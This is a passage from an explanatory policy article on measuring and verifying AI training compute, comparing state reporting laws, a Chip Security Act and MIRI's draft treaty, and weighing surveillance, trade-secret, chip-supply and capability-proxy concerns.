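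Ansari also advises governments to fund research into the missing devices before passing laws that rely on them, because a law that nobody can enforce would damage the regulator's credibility.

### A test for judging a scheme

Whether a measurement scheme is good enough depends on the rule it supports, the likely adversary, the error the rule can tolerate, the information the scheme reveals and the time available. The table applies these criteria to three of the rules above, each facing a different kind of adversary.

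| | State laws with a 10^26 threshold | Chip Security Act | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Report on models above the threshold | Keep exported chips out of forbidden destinations | Train no model above 10^24 FLOP |
| Main adversary | A company | A smuggling network | A state |
| Tolerable error | Tens of percent, unless the total is close to the threshold | Large enough to miss some chips, but not a major smuggling ring | Less than 1% of a large data centre's work over several months |
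| Information revealed | One total per model | Approximate location of each chip | Kind of work at every large site, and the methods used in permitted runs |
| Time available | Weeks or months | A year to introduce the first mechanisms | Possibly less than two days to detect a run |
| Evidence that fits | Billing records now, attested operation counts later | Pings, with inspections to follow up | Inspectors on site, then network taps and re-execution |

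For the state laws, a meter that might miss up to 30% of operations would still be useful. A developer whose meter showed less than 7 × 10^25 FLOP could not have reached the threshold on those chips, and only developers with higher readings would need further checks.

The same meter would be useless for enforcing MIRI's ban. If 20,000 H100s ran inference for 146 days, they would perform about 10^26 operations, and a forbidden run could fit into 1% of that. Even the best result from the experiments on power readings would leave room for about 15 such runs. The training classifier would not be accurate enough either, because its 3% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 2 million chip-hours of inference as training, three times as many as the forbidden run would take.

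Those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours, so a weekly report might arrive after the model was finished. That may be acceptable if inspectors can then find and delete the model, but someone could have copied the weights elsewhere by then.

When no available evidence passes the test, negotiators can change the rule. A ban on switching on certain chips is much easier to verify than a limit on what they compute, because electricity meters can show whether the chips are running. The notes at If Anyone Builds It suggest instead connecting chips with slow cables, so that they can run models but cannot efficiently train large ones. Improvements in decentralised training make this less reliable each year. Such rules can be verified with existing tools, but they forbid more legitimate work than the rules they replace.

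### Surveillance and concentrated power

A system that tracks chips and their work could give governments a great deal of power. Ansari cites warnings that officials could misuse chip registries, that established AI companies could shape the rules to exclude competitors, and that countries with few chips would have little say. MIRI's limit is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices, so it would probably bring many university and small-company clusters under supervision.

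Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that the alternative is worse because a few people could end up controlling a superintelligent system with little public oversight. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards. Their argument will persuade people who think superintelligence is near and dangerous, but it does little to justify intrusive monitoring for a state reporting law, where the harm is inaccurate reporting.

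A better general reply is to separate measurement from control. States object most strongly to devices that let a foreign government disable their chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and cannot shut them down remotely, and a compute meter can work the same way. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

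### Trade secrets and feasibility

Developers also worry about leaks. Amodo proposes agreeing on a short list of claims and disclosing nothing else, which suits a threshold rule well. This is harder with broader rules, and Scher and colleagues list the exposure of sensitive information as a drawback of their plan. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. Negotiators will therefore have to decide how much exposure to accept for a given rule.

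The industry has also argued that tracking chips is impractical. But in November 2026, Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. Lawmakers should be sceptical of similar claims about metering and ask for engineering evidence.

Metering is harder than ping-based location checks. Software on existing chips can answer a ping while a trusted server times the reply, but a trustworthy operation count needs a protected counter, which no chip yet has. Deadlines may also slip. Rehman notes that the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act allowed 180 days for the first tracking mechanisms, while the 2026 version allows a year, and suspects that industry pressure caused the change.

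### Dependence on a few chipmakers

On-chip measurement is practical only because a few companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips. A government with influence over those companies could have meters built into most new chips worldwide. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, partly to escape this kind of influence. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up such efforts.

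Ansari estimates that the opportunity could close as early as 2032 or last until about 2036. On-chip metering takes so long to develop that even a programme that began in 2027 would miss the earlier date. Both dates are rough, but they are a reason to start with measures that do not depend on a new chip, such as a registry of existing chips. The concentration matters less for a treaty, because a rival state would want to inspect the measuring devices or build its own anyway.

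### Compute as a guide to capability

The most serious objection is that a compute total, even if measured perfectly, may become less useful to a regulator each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years, which is below even the European threshold.

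Developers can also improve a model in ways that barely count toward a training threshold. Ansari's examples include letting the model do more computation when it answers a question, fine-tuning an existing model, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. A developer could train a large model, keep it private and release a distilled version that falls below the threshold. An account of all the developer's chips would still include the large model's training, which is a reason to meter all computation instead of only the runs that lead to a release.

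Regulators could lower the thresholds as methods improve, but each reduction would cover more developers. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers could eventually be powerful enough to matter, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those, so their plan restricts research as well as computation. European advisers have instead recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they are concerned that the current one will cover too many models.

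For a reporting law, the usual answer is to use compute as a first filter to select models for close examination, then base further decisions on tests of those models. The filter only has to catch most of the important cases, and legislators can update it. A treaty that bans training above a fixed amount of compute has no second stage of testing. Once a dangerous model can be trained within the limit, the treaty can fail in its purpose even if every measurement is accurate and every party complies.
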